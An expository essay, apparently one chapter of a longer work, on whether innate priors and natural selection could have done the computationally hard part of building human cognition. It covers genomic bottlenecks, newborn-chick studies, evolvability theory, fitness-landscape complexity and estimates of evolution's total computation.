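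Zador estimates that the brain has about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 connections. Naming one neuron out of 10^11 takes 37 bits, so a list of where every connection goes would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times the capacity of the whole genome. (Zador says at least a million times, which is slightly more than his figures give.) The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so its genome has ample room for a complete list.

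Experience is unlikely to supply the missing detail either. LeCun later estimated that a four-year-old's eyes have delivered about 9 × 10^14 bits. Even if her brain kept every bit, that would fill only a quarter of the full list. Much of the wiring must therefore come from rules applied repeatedly or from chance.

The shortage of space is less restrictive than it looks, because development can build connections from rules, without the genome having to list them. In Zador's simplest example, each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours, and that one short rule specifies a grid of any size. A short rule can also express a powerful prior, so the size of the genome limits which priors evolution can express but not how much a prior can exclude. In the table above, the instruction "ignore everything except the first thousand positions" would reduce a million-bit class of parity rules to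 a thousand-bit one.

Another of Zador's examples is the rule "find the network that plays Go as well as possible", given the rules of the game. This rule is also short, but following it takes an enormous amount of computing. A compact genome could likewise hold instructions that take a lot of work to carry out, so we can't infer from its length how much work it takes to grow a brain, let alone how much it took to find the instructions.

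The limit doesn't rule out innate grammar either. A grammar set by forty on-off switches would take 40 bits. Even the BabyLM baseline, with its 120 million adjustable numbers, would fill less than a third of the genome at 16 bits a number, though it would not fit in the functional tenth without compression. Since the genome has room for a grammar, showing that children aren't born with one requires evidence about children.

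Zador suspects that the genome's limited capacity is useful, because a genome that can't store every detail of one solution may have to keep the parts that work in many situations. He argues that the human genome could have been bigger, since the marbled lungfish's is more than 40 times larger. This argument is weak because much of the lungfish's extra DNA consists of repeated sequences, and a larger genome need not hold more instructions.

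### Networks grown from a small genome

Zador and his colleagues later tested the idea on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024). They gave every neuron in a large network a short binary label. A much smaller network, representing the genome, takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running the smaller network on every pair of neurons produces the whole large network.

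The researchers developed the two networks together:

1. Train the large network briefly on its task.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the large network's connection strengths.
3. Replace the large network with the approximate copy that the small one generates, and start again.

After many rounds, they tested the generated network on new images before it had done any learning of its own. Guessing would score 10 per cent on each of these tasks.

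| Task | Compression | Score before learning | Score of a fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

In the first row, fewer than 2,000 numbers replaced 636,010. The same method compressed another network about 3,500-fold, and that network played a video game almost perfectly from the start.

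These networks performed well before training, but they did not always learn better than random ones. On the photographs, a generated network followed the same learning curve as a random one, starting from a later point. A network that had inherited its connections from the digit task learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than a random one, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. Other transfers went better. When Shuvaev and colleagues passed on only the lowest layer from the photograph task, a new network reached 50 per cent on house numbers in 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 when they copied the layer without compression. A simulated cheetah with a compressed controller ran normally, while uncompressed versions often tumbled or slid on their backs. The compressed version also adapted faster to stronger gravity.

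There is some evidence that a tight bottleneck preserves what is generally useful, but whether it does depends on the task and on which layers pass through it. Some skills may also compress better than others. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) tested the method on parity and on a memory task, and found that the connections for the memory task were harder to compress.

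The experiments show that a small set of rules can encode a skill, but not that such rules can be found with little computation. For the digits, the researchers ran 500 rounds with 10,000 images each, or five million presentations in all. An ordinary network reaches 98 per cent accuracy after about 20 passes through the 60,000 training images, or 1.2 million presentations. Producing a network that needed no training of its own therefore took about four times as many presentations as training an ordinary one. The method also copies what each generation has learned into the next generation's genome, which biological inheritance doesn't do. None of the compression ratios is close to the brain's 600,000.

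### Newborn chicks and human infants

Elizabeth Spelke's theory of core knowledge is the best-known proposal about what the human genome supplies. *UG Is Still a Viable Hypothesis*, a commentary that defends the idea of an innate universal grammar (UG), summarises the theory as the claim that innate principles constrain what people know about particular subjects, including objects, number, space and other minds, and guide what they learn later. According to Spelke's principles for objects, for example, things move along continuous paths and can't pass through each other.

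Most of the evidence comes from how long infants look at things. *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* describes how researchers show an infant the same scene until she loses interest, and then a scene that differs in one respect. If she looks longer at the new scene, she has noticed the difference. A baby who stares when a ball seems to roll through a wall may have expected the wall to stop it.

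But few of these infants are newborns. *A cross-cultural investigation of people’s intuitive beliefs about the origins of cognition* reports that published studies of this type find the core abilities at an average age of 0.198 years, or about ten weeks. That is very early compared with the two and a half years that ordinary adults guessed in the same study, but it leaves time for learning. By ten weeks, a baby who is awake for eight hours a day has been looking around for nearly 600 hours, which is longer than all the video in the SAYCam collection.

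Critics also doubt particular items on the list. *Primary Cognitive Categories Are Determined by Their Invariances* says that infants acquire object permanence, the ability to keep a hidden object in mind, at around five months. It adds that Spelke's list omits shape, although shape strongly influences how children sort objects, and that animals and people break the rule against sudden changes of motion. The late appearance of object permanence doesn't show that it is learned, because innate traits can appear well after birth, as teeth do. *What do We Know about Neonatal Cognition?* describes how researchers have long attributed changes in infants' behaviour either to maturation or to learning, and looking times alone can't distinguish the two.

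To separate what is innate from what is learned, a researcher would have to control everything an infant sees from birth. Nobody can do this with children, but it is possible with chicks, which walk on their first day and don't need a parent. Justin Wood and colleagues hatch chicks in darkness and raise each one alone in a chamber where the only object is a virtual one on a screen. Later they show the chick that object from unfamiliar angles beside a different object and record which one it stays near.

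*Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) describes an experiment in which chicks recognised the object they were reared with across large changes in its appearance. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) lists other abilities that chicks develop after being reared with a single object, including object permanence and picking an object out from its background. It contrasts the chicks with machine learning systems that need thousands to millions of labelled images.

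This is weaker evidence for a rich innate endowment than it looks, because a machine given similar visual experience can learn the same skill. The 2023 study built a virtual copy of the chamber, recorded what an animal moving around in it would see, and trained vision transformers (a general-purpose type of image network) on the recordings. The training relied on images close together in time usually showing the same thing. The networks also learned to recognise the object from new angles. The comparison slightly favours the machines, because the researchers used labelled images to fit a classifier that read out what the networks had learned. Even so, with one general assumption about time, the networks learned much of what might have seemed to require built-in knowledge of objects. Chicks seem to depend on something similar, since Wood and Wood found that they don't develop this ability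 unless the objects they see move smoothly.

The chick still inherits a good deal, including the urge to stay near the first object it sees. Some innate preferences are quite specific. Zador cites monkeys that preferred faces the first time they saw any. Monkeys and human infants still have to learn which face belongs to whom.

Some of what looks innate may come from experience before birth. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) proposes, as its title indicates, that networks can become organised like a newborn's visual system when trained on input like that available before birth. If animals also learn this organisation before birth, the genome has to specify less of it.

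### A language prior distilled into a network

None of these animals learns a language. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) studied what a built-in prior could do for a language learner. They tried to give a neural network the preferences of Yang and Piantadosi's learner, which favours grammars with short descriptions. That learner needs few examples but can take up to seven days to learn one small artificial language.

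McCoy and Griffiths used meta-learning, in which a network is trained on many tasks so that it learns new ones more easily. In each of 25,000 rounds, they drew an artificial language from the prior, trained a copy of the network on some of the language's strings, and tested the copy on others. They then adjusted the original network's starting values so that the next copy would learn better.

The resulting network learned each of the 56 test languages in at most five minutes, from about as few examples as the Bayesian learner. The same network with random starting values needed about ten times as many examples. A prior can evidently reduce both the data and the computing a learner needs, although producing this one took 25,000 rounds of practice.

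The prior helped only slightly with English. The researchers trained both networks on 8.6 million words that parents had spoken to children, then measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. The network with the prior scored 19.66 and the one without it 19.75. A prior should matter more when data are scarce, and in their preprint McCoy and Griffiths (2023) reported 51.2 with the prior and 57.4 without it for small networks trained on a thirty-second of the text, about 270,000 words. The prior also helped with phrases nested inside phrases, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen". A separate comment, *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, denies that the networks learned English rapidly.

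Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, think the practice gives the network useful mechanisms, such as a counter, rather than a preference for simple grammars. They found that practice on one well-chosen language could help as much as practice on 5,000, and a preference for simple grammars can't come from a single grammar. The benefit disappeared when they used a type of network that can't develop counters. McCoy and Griffiths had earlier found that removing recursion from the practice languages made the network much worse at test languages that require it, which fits either account.

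Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors..."*, found that McCoy and Griffiths's network had not learned some of the rules. In one language, every string is a number of a's followed by the same number of b's. After 1,000 training strings, the longest with 16 a's, the network was correct for strings of up to 38 a's but ended longer ones too soon. With a hundred times as many training strings, the limit rose only to 45. The Bayesian learner finds the actual rule, which works at any length. The original test did not reveal the network's failure because it scored only the 25 most common strings. Well and colleagues also found that performance on new strings got worse if training went on longer than McCoy and Griffiths had allowed.

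The tenfold saving holds for the common strings of small artificial languages, but it is not evidence that anyone has reproduced a child's prior. If Goodale and colleagues are right, a useful prior might consist of a few simple mechanisms, which would take up very little of a genome.

### Priors that leave something to learn

How much an innate advantage weakens the existence argument depends on how hard the prior is to find, though critics sometimes write as if every such advantage counted against it. For example, a genome could easily hold a list of the hidden subset of 100 bits for noisy parity, or a rule that makes a visual system treat a shape the same way wherever it appears. Either would make learning far easier for a newborn. As far as anyone knows, no fast method can recover the hidden subset from noisy examples, but engineers built the rule about shapes into their networks decades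 ago. Zador notes that they took it partly from studies of the visual cortex.

The existence argument would still hold if a child's innate priors were like the rule about shapes, the assumption that successive images usually show the same thing, or a mechanism for counting. Such priors are short and apply to many tasks, and engineers can write them down or find them by training. A child who starts with them still has to learn most of what she will know, and a machine could start with them too.

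Much of the human prior is probably general in this way. People have been writing for only about 5,000 years, and for most of that time few could read, so natural selection has had little opportunity to put reading into the genome. The same is true of algebra and driving, yet people learn all three, in some cases within months. They may be using older abilities to do so, but those abilities can't include knowledge of the alphabet or the rules of the road.

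If children learn language or understand other people only because they inherit a prior like the hidden subset, an answer that no feasible search could find, their success shows just that the remaining steps are easy. The evidence from infants and chicks doesn't rule this out for every part of cognition, and neither does the size of the genome, since 100 bits would be enough to hold such an answer. A defender of the existence argument would then have to show that natural selection could find the answer with an amount of computation that someone else could carry out.

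## What natural selection can find in feasible time

If children inherit the hard part of cognition, natural selection had to find it first. An appeal to innateness therefore still requires a search, but one carried out by evolution rather than by the child. Whether this helps or hurts the existence argument depends on what mutation and selection can find in feasible time.

### Valiant's definition of evolvability

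In the mid-2000s the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a definition of what can evolve with realistic resources, which he called evolvability. Reyzin (2020), in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, sets it out formally. An organism faces situations described by n yes-or-no conditions, which occur with probabilities given by a distribution D. An ideal function f gives the best response to each situation, either 1 or −1. Evolution then proceeds as follows:

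1. **Representation.** The organism carries a rule r, taken from a fixed set of rules that are quick to compute.
2. **Mutation.** A fast random procedure produces p variants of r.
3. **Estimated performance.** Each variant meets s random situations. It scores 1 when it agrees with f and −1 when it doesn't, and its performance is the average.
4. **Selection.** A variant is beneficial if it beats its parent by at least a tolerance t. If there are any beneficial variants, one of them replaces the parent. Otherwise a variant with about the same score as the parent does.

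The true performance, which the organism's experiences only estimate, is

Perf(r) = E[f(x) r(x)],

where x is a random situation from D. It runs from −1 for a rule that is always wrong to 1 for a perfect one.

A class of functions is evolvable if a single choice of representation and mutation procedure lets evolution very probably reach a performance of at least 1 − ε on every function in the class, from any starting rule. The number of variants, experiences and generations may grow no faster than a polynomial in n and 1/ε, and the tolerance may shrink no faster than one over such a polynomial. Bhattacharya (2013) explains in *Evolution and Computational Learning Theory* that the experiences can belong to one organism or be spread over several.

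Suppose a plant does best if it flowers exactly when the weather is warm and wet. Warmth, wetness and wind each occur half the time, independently. Mutations can add a condition to the plant's rule for when to flower, or remove one.

| Rule for flowering | Share of situations with the best response | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 25% | −0.5 |
| When windy | 50% | 0 |
| When warm and windy | 75% | 0.5 |
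| When warm, wet and windy | 87.5% | 0.75 |
| When warm and wet | 100% | 1 |

Wind is irrelevant to when the plant should flower, but a plant that always flowers still gains by flowering only when it is windy, because it then flowers less often at the wrong time. Each later row is also an improvement on the one before and only one mutation away from it, and the last mutation removes the mistaken wind condition. Evolution succeeds here because a partly correct rule brings part of the benefit of the correct one.

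The tolerance matters because small advantages are hard to detect. Estimating an average to within t takes on the order of 1/t² experiences, so detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes tens of thousands. If the advantage halves with every added condition, the number of experiences needed to detect it quadruples, and the process soon becomes infeasible.

### Learning from averages

Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that evolvability is equivalent to learning from correlational statistical queries. In learning from statistical queries, a learner never receives single examples. It asks for an average over the data, such as how often it is warm when flowering is the best response, and gets an answer that is accurate to within a tolerance. With correlational queries, the learner can only propose a rule and ask how well it correlates with the target. The answer is an estimate of the rule's performance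 in Valiant's model.

One half of the proof is easy, because a learner can imitate evolution by submitting each variant as a query. For the other half, Feldman had to turn any learner of this kind into a mutation procedure. As Reyzin outlines, Feldman first reduced each query to the question of whether a correlation exceeds some threshold, then designed an evolutionary process that obtains the answers through selection.

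Angelino and Kanade (2018), in *Attribute-Efficient Evolvability of Linear Functions*, point out that this general construction may pass through very complicated intermediate rules, which they doubt cells could carry out. A function that is evolvable in Valiant's sense may therefore be unable to evolve in an actual organism.

The equivalence favours the existence argument in one respect. A computer with random labelled examples can estimate all the averages it needs, so it can efficiently learn anything evolvable. An earlier theorem of Michael Kearns implies that it can do so even if some labels are wrong. If the innate part of cognition came from an evolvable class, engineers could find it with polynomial resources. However, they would need examples labelled with the responses that natural selection favoured, which are not the same as a record of what people do.

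Parity functions are an example of what cannot feasibly be learned from averages. When all strings are equally likely, every wrong parity rule does no better than chance, so its performance is exactly zero. Selection therefore cannot favour a nearly correct rule over any other wrong one. Reyzin gives a lower bound on the number of queries a learner needs. If a class contains d functions that are almost uncorrelated with one another, a learner whose queries have tolerance t must make at least (dt² − 1)/2 of them. For parity over 100 bits, d is 2^100. With a tolerance of 0.001, the learner needs more than 10^23 queries, each of which corresponds to testing one variant.

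This difficulty remains even if every label is correct. Gaussian elimination would then find the hidden subset, but it needs each equation separately. A fitness score combines all of an organism's experiences into one number, and the equations can't be recovered from it. Most machine learning methods would have the same trouble. Reyzin lists many methods that can run on statistical queries, including versions of gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks. Gaussian elimination is among the few listed that can't.

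Like the other hardness results in this dispute, the parity result applies to a whole family of functions. It means that no single mutation procedure can succeed in feasible time for every subset the environment might reward.

### Rules that can evolve

Whether a class is evolvable depends on which situations occur and on how selection penalises mistakes. *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions* (Feldman, 2018) surveys the known results and adds two new ones. The table gives some of these results and the result for parity. A conjunction is a rule such as "warm and wet". A linear threshold rule adds up weighted conditions and responds if the total is high enough.

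| Class | Distribution of situations | Penalty for mistakes | Evolvable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | All combinations equally likely | Right or wrong | Yes |
| Conjunctions | Any | Right or wrong | No |
| Conjunctions | Any | Squared error | Yes |
| Linear thresholds | Any | Right or wrong | No |
| Linear thresholds with a clear margin | Any | Squared error | Yes |
| Parities | All combinations equally likely | Either | No |

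The word "any" means one mutation procedure has to work for every distribution. Even simple conjunctions fail this test if a response can only be right or wrong, because under some distributions being partly correct brings nearly no advantage. They pass if responses can take intermediate values and the penalty is the square of the error. Feldman considers graded responses realistic, since the amount of protein a gene produces usually varies over a range.

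Evolution is also easier when a rule depends on only a few conditions. Angelino and Kanade cite a study of yeast in which 157 regulating proteins controlled 4,410 genes, with an average of about three regulators per gene. They proved that linear rules with few inputs can evolve under a broad class of smooth distributions. The number of generations depends on how many inputs the target rule uses, not on how many are available, although the number of variants per generation grows with the number available.

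None of these classes resembles a human mind. They show that selection can efficiently assemble some useful rules, but nobody knows whether the innate basis of language belongs to an evolvable class.

Valiant's original model also leaves out sex and changing environments, which later work added. Varun Kanade included recombination in 2011 and found that it can reduce the number of generations, because a population can then carry out many queries in parallel. These queries are still correlational, so parity still cannot evolve in feasible time. Feldman (2010) considered changing targets in *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability*, and proved that, for a fixed distribution and squared error, any class learnable from statistical queries can evolve with very little risk of performance falling along the way. A population could then adjust to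 a new target without first losing the performance it had.

Development is harder to add to the model, in which a mutation changes a behavioural rule directly. A real mutation changes a genome, and a brain then develops from that genome. The model also allows any fast mutation procedure, including ones that no known biology could carry out, and doesn't explain where the procedure comes from. Its negative results are therefore stronger evidence about real organisms, and its positive results are weaker evidence.

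### Peaks that take too long to reach

Biologists often picture evolution as a climb on a fitness landscape, where each genotype's height is its fitness and its neighbours differ from it by one mutation. A local peak is a genotype that no single mutation improves. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, showed that a population can take a long time to reach even a local peak, let alone the highest one.

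He used the NK model, in which each of N genes makes a contribution to fitness that depends on its own state and the states of K other genes. For K of two or more, he proved that finding a local peak is PLS-complete. This means it is at least as hard as any other problem where the goal is a solution that no small change improves and a computer can check the small changes quickly. On some of these landscapes, every uphill path from certain starting points is exponentially long. If some problem of this type has no polynomial-time method, as theorists generally believe, then no form of evolution can reach a local peak in polynomial time on every landscape with K = 2.

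*Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019) describes a construction from Kaznatcheev's 2019 paper that shows how climbs become so long. The construction assumes that the fittest available mutant always takes over. It adds two genes to a landscape where the climb takes k steps, producing one where it takes 2(k + 1). A two-gene landscape with a two-step climb becomes a four-gene landscape with a six-step climb, then a six-gene landscape with a 14-step climb. At 100 genes the climb takes about 2 × 10^15 steps, although the peak differs from the starting point in at most 100 genes.

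This is evidence against the assumption that natural selection must have optimised the brain. It weakens the existence argument less, because that argument requires only that evolution produced a human mind, not the best possible one. A population on a hard landscape can keep improving for an enormous time, and University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution* suggests that complexity could allow open-ended evolution in this way. The proofs also assume that the landscape never changes and that the number of genes is fixed. A change in the environment could make a peak easier or harder for a population to reach, and a duplicated gene adds directions in which the population can move.

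### Finding a new function

In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014), Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues studied a different task, in which a population has to discover a function it doesn't yet have. They considered DNA sequences of length L, written in four letters. In the simplest case, a sequence performs the new function if it differs from an ideal sequence in at most a certain share of its positions, and all other sequences are equally fit.

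A random sequence matches the ideal one in about a quarter of its positions, so random mutations push a population towards a 75 per cent mismatch, even if it starts much closer. If the function tolerates less mismatch than that, the expected time to find it grows exponentially with L.

For example, suppose L is 1,000, about the length of a bacterial gene, and a sequence can still perform the function with errors in half its positions. Around 10^538 sequences then work, but they make up about one in 10^64 of all sequences. Bacteria have had at most about 10^14 generations since life began.

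Chatterjee and colleagues then tested the usual explanations of how evolution could find a target in feasible time. Running polynomially many searches in parallel doesn't help if they start far from the target. Recombination speeds up the search by at most a factor proportional to L, which makes little difference when the search takes exponential time. The search can still take exponential time even if there are exponentially many targets scattered at random. In some of their models, a smooth slope towards the target doesn't help either if it doesn't extend far enough.

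One proposed mechanism that does work is called regeneration. Gene duplication, or some other rearrangement of the genome, repeatedly produces copies of an existing sequence that is only k mutations from the new function, where k doesn't grow with the sequence length L. Most copies mutate in other ways and never reach the function, but new ones keep replacing them. Suppose three particular changes to a sequence of 1,000 letters are needed. The chance that a copy's first three mutations are the right ones, in any order, is 3!/(3 × 1,000)³, or about one in 4.5 billion. A sequence twice as long needs eight times as many copies, so the number of copies needed grows polynomially with length. This calculation assumes no help from selection, which could shorten the search.

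Regeneration needs a starting point near the target, so evolution can solve a new problem quickly if it has already solved a similar one. Human brains plausibly meet this condition in part, because they evolved from the brains of other apes, not from random DNA. But nobody has shown that the whole path to language consists of steps with a small k. The model also treats only one sequence and one function at a time, and it leaves out how organisms develop. A single mutation that alters how long brain cells keep dividing could change many connections at once.

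Chatterjee and colleagues mention another possibility, that sequences with useful functions are so common that a large random sample will contain one. Researchers once isolated a new RNA enzyme from a pool of random sequences. Chatterjee and colleagues accept this explanation for short sequences but not as a general solution for long ones.

### Three theories that leave the hard work to evolution

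Iris van Rooij, who led the paper with the Ingenia Theorem, had earlier worked on a proof about this very move from learning to evolution. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, a group that included her, start from the problem of choosing a good action in every situation a person might meet. According to classical rationality, people choose the action with the highest expected value, and this is intractable in general. Three theories try to avoid the difficulty:

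- **Resource-rationality** holds that people make the best use of limited time and thought, with the help of shortcuts. Its proponents Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths suggest that evolution has already found good decision methods for most of our choices.
- **The adaptive toolbox**, a theory associated with Gerd Gigerenzer, holds that people use simple rules that ignore most information. One such rule is to guess that, of two cities, the one you have heard of is larger. Evolution has matched the rules to the situations where they work.
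- **Massive modularity** holds that the whole mind consists of specialised modules, such as one for detecting cheats, each of which uses only limited information. Tooby, whose joke gave the short version of the existence argument, was an early proponent. Evolution is supposed to have built the modules.

In all three theories thinking is easy because evolution supplied the right equipment. Rich and colleagues ask how hard it is to find that equipment. They define a general adaptation problem with the following inputs:

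- a set S of situations, and a perception function p that turns each situation s into what the organism perceives;
- a set of possible actions, and a function m that scores actions in a given situation from 0 to 1;
- a class of permitted architectures, each of which turns perceptions into actions and may have a cost;
- a minimum average score v, which must be above zero, and a maximum cost d.

The task is to find a permitted architecture C such that

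(1/|S|) Σ m(C(p(s)), s) ≥ v and cost(C) ≤ d,

where the sum runs over all situations in S. Setting v low covers theories in which decisions need only be good enough.

Each theory limits the permitted architectures differently. A toolbox is one decision function that uses only k of the n bits in a perception, with k much smaller than n. A modular mind has several functions that each use only k bits, though together they may use all n. The number of modules must be at most a third of the number of situations, so the mind cannot be a list with a separate entry for each situation. A resource-rational architecture is a single function that is penalized for the resources it uses.

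Rich and colleagues prove that the adaptation problem is NP-hard for all three by translating a known NP-hard puzzle, Exact Cover by 3-Sets, into adaptation problems. The puzzle is to decide whether some of the triples in a given collection together contain every item exactly once. With the items 1 to 6 and the triples {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}, the first and last triples are a solution. There is no known fast method for larger puzzles. If evolution could quickly find a suitable toolbox in every environment, the same process would quickly solve every such puzzle.

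Classical rationality, by contrast, is tractable to supply to an organism. A short program can list every combination of actions and possible situations, calculate the values and pick the best action, and its length stays the same however complicated the world becomes. But the organism would take an astronomical time to decide anything, because it would have to work through all those combinations. Rich and colleagues don't claim that people decide this way, or that nothing else would have stopped classical rationality from evolving. They conclude that the three alternatives have no advantage over it until somebody explains how evolution found the equipment they need.

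The paper also answers the objection that evolution works by chance and has no goal. Its result applies to randomised searches too, given the standard belief that randomness doesn't make NP-hard problems tractable. Adding cultural evolution, another search process, doesn't remove the limit either.

### All environments, or the ones that evolution met

The proof treats the environment as an input, so S, p and m can be anything that fits the definition, including environments built to encode a difficult puzzle. NP-hardness therefore means that no efficient process can adapt organisms to every such environment. It does not show how hard it was to adapt organisms to Earth. Guerzhoy's objection to the Ingenia Theorem applies here almost unchanged.

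In some environments, natural selection can find a suitable toolbox quickly. Suppose an animal perceives 100 features of a berry, and berries are poisonous exactly when they are red. A suitable toolbox needs only one feature, so trying each in turn takes at most 100 tests. In Valiant's terms, even a rule with several features can evolve quickly if getting part of it right improves fitness. An environment that rewarded only the parity of 50 features would be much harder, but it is difficult to think of a natural example.

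The theorem's standard of success is also stricter than any evolution had to meet. It requires a process that finds a suitable architecture whenever one exists. Natural selection doesn't guarantee this. Lineages die out, and only one living species has human language. Natural selection could have produced human cognition once even if it usually fails to find such an architecture.

Rich and colleagues nearly concede the point about environments. They suspect that the world is "friendly" to cognition and perhaps to evolution, meaning that it tends to present solvable tasks, but they say this is not yet an explanation. Their relocation argument is a sound criticism of anyone who calls cognition easy because evolution did the hard part. But it doesn't show that the hard part was infeasible, which would require a proof about the environments our ancestors lived in.

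If they had to bet, they would bet that evolution only partly shaped human cognition and left people able to configure their own strategies. This would get around some of the limits on what can evolve. For example, natural selection can't efficiently find an arbitrary hidden subset in the parity problem, but an animal that inherited Gaussian elimination, which is a short procedure, could find the subset from clean examples within its lifetime.

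A short procedure is easy to inherit but may still be hard to find. In the result about classical rationality, a program of fixed length counts as tractable to supply, however large the fixed amount of work needed to discover it. If a learning procedure took 100 bits to write down and every partial version were useless, blind search would need about 10^30 attempts. The search would need far fewer if each partial version already helped the animal that had it.

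## Whether evolution could have paid for a hard search, or was lucky

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, cite a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. Natural selection may therefore have made at least 10^30 attempts, a search that nobody else can repeat. How much this weakens the existence argument depends on how large the search was, and on whether Earth needed a typical amount of search or was lucky.

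### The bill in FLOPs

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report on how much computing it would take to train an AI with a transformative effect on the economy, estimated the bill by multiplying three numbers. Animals with neurons have existed for about 600 million years, or roughly 10^16 seconds. Cotra assumes that the average ancestor over that time had a nervous system like that of a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any moment. She credits each with 10,000 FLOP a second, slightly more than one for each of the 7,500 or so synapses in *C. elegans*:

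10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second = 10^41 FLOP.

Large brains add little to this total. By her figures, the seven billion people of 2020 performed about 7 × 10^24 FLOP a second, less than the worms' 10^25, and there were no people for nearly all of the 600 million years. A supercomputer that performs 10^18 operations a second would need about three quadrillion years to match the total.

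Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons instead. They assumed 10^19 insects with about 100,000 neurons each, as many as a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons. They estimated that a computer would need a speed of between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP per second to rerun a billion years of evolution in one year, or between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP in total. (Their own inputs give a lower end a thousand times higher, at about 3 × 10^41.) Most of this range comes from the assumed level of detail in simulating a neuron. A coarse model needs about one operation per neuron per second and a very detailed one about ten billion. By comparison, Cotra's uncertainty about the number of nematodes covers a factor of only a hundred.

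Evolution's computation can also be estimated from energy. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt converted the energy Earth receives from the Sun into computation at the efficiency of a human brain or a human body, and got upper bounds of 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 FLOP. Both are close to Cotra's estimate, but they depend on how much of the sunlight powers computation. Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 watts. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP a second on 20 watts, 600 million years of sunlight could power about 10^47 FLOP, so the two bounds hold only if less than a millionth of that sunlight powered computation.

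All these estimates leave out the animals' environment. A forum post, *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, objects that anyone who reran evolution would have to simulate the environment as well. A reply suggests that simple games, played for an enormously long time, might be enough. If a simulation used as much computation for the environment as for the nervous systems, each worm's share of the environment would get 10,000 operations a second, which is very little for soil, chemistry, weather and other worms. Shulman and Bostrom accept that exact physical simulation would take an infeasible amount of computation, and that robots in the real world might need millions of years, but they doubt that a copy of nature is the best environment for evolving intelligence.

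There are also reasons to think evolution used more computation than the search required. Much of natural selection went into things like the race between parasites and immune systems, and reliably lethal mutations kept appearing. Shulman and Bostrom say an engineer could avoid such waste, but that no one knows whether this would reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Cotra also expects that engineers could use smaller populations and less noisy tests of fitness. She gives about a 10 per cent chance that training a transformative system with 2020 methods would take more computation than her evolution estimate.

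### How much blind search the bill covers

If every one of the 10^41 operations had tested a complete design for an animal, a blind search could have settled at most about 136 yes-or-no choices, because 10^41 is about 2^136. That assumption is far too generous, since testing one worm takes a worm's lifetime of operations. The table compares this with other numbers of trials. The first row assumes a population of ten million, which Shulman and Bostrom give as an upper limit for humans before agriculture, over six million years, with 25-year generations.

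| Trials | Number | Bits a blind search can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals in the human lineage since it split from chimpanzees | 2 × 10^12 | 41 |
| Creatures that have ever lived, Baum's lower figure | 10^30 | 100 |
| Creatures that have ever lived, Baum's upper figure | 10^40 | 133 |
| Every FLOP in Cotra's estimate | 10^41 | 136 |
| The same budget on each of 10^22 planets | 10^63 | 209 |

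Natural selection preserves 78 megabytes of the human genome, or about 620 million bits. Blind guessing at whole genomes can't have produced that sequence. Either something guided the search, or a great many different genomes would have worked, or the outcome was extraordinarily lucky.

Guidance greatly reduces the number of trials a search needs. If the 620 million bits came in pieces of ten, each useful without the others, finding one piece would take about a thousand trials, and finding all 62 million would take about 60 billion. The target was also certainly larger than one sequence, since nearly everyone alive has a different genome. But for blind search to be feasible, all but 136 of the 620 million bits would have to make no difference, and natural selection would not then have preserved those stretches of DNA.

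So selection must have guided most of the search, but part of it could still have been blind. If some essential part of the brain's design took 100 bits and was useless until complete, there might have been just enough creatures in Earth's history to find it by chance. An engineer with 10^27 operations could search only 90 bits, even if testing each design took a single operation. Evolution could therefore have solved a narrow range of problems by brute force that engineers could not.

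Most of those creatures, such as bacteria, could not have found the last missing component of a primate's brain. If that component separated humans from chimpanzees, only the first row of the table applies, and the blind stretch was at most about 41 bits unless evolution was lucky. Each of those trials took a lot of computation because it tested a human-sized brain, but even ten million such brains running for six million years come to only about 2 × 10^36 FLOP, or one part in 50,000 of Cotra's total.

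### Bits per generation

A guided search is limited instead by how fast selection can add information to a species. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the simplest version of this limit. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive to breed, selection has eliminated seven-eighths of the possibilities, which is three bits of information. For mammals, he estimates about one bit per generation, shared among all the genes under selection.

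The argument comes from Robert Worden, who in 1995 derived a limit on how fast a species can gain information through evolution. He measures information in the species' observable features. For example, a population gains one bit when it goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to entirely blue-eyed. If each pair has N offspring, the long-term gain is less than about log₂(N/2) bits per generation, whether or not the species reproduces sexually. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022), Worden defends this result against the physicist David MacKay's finding that sex greatly raises the limit.

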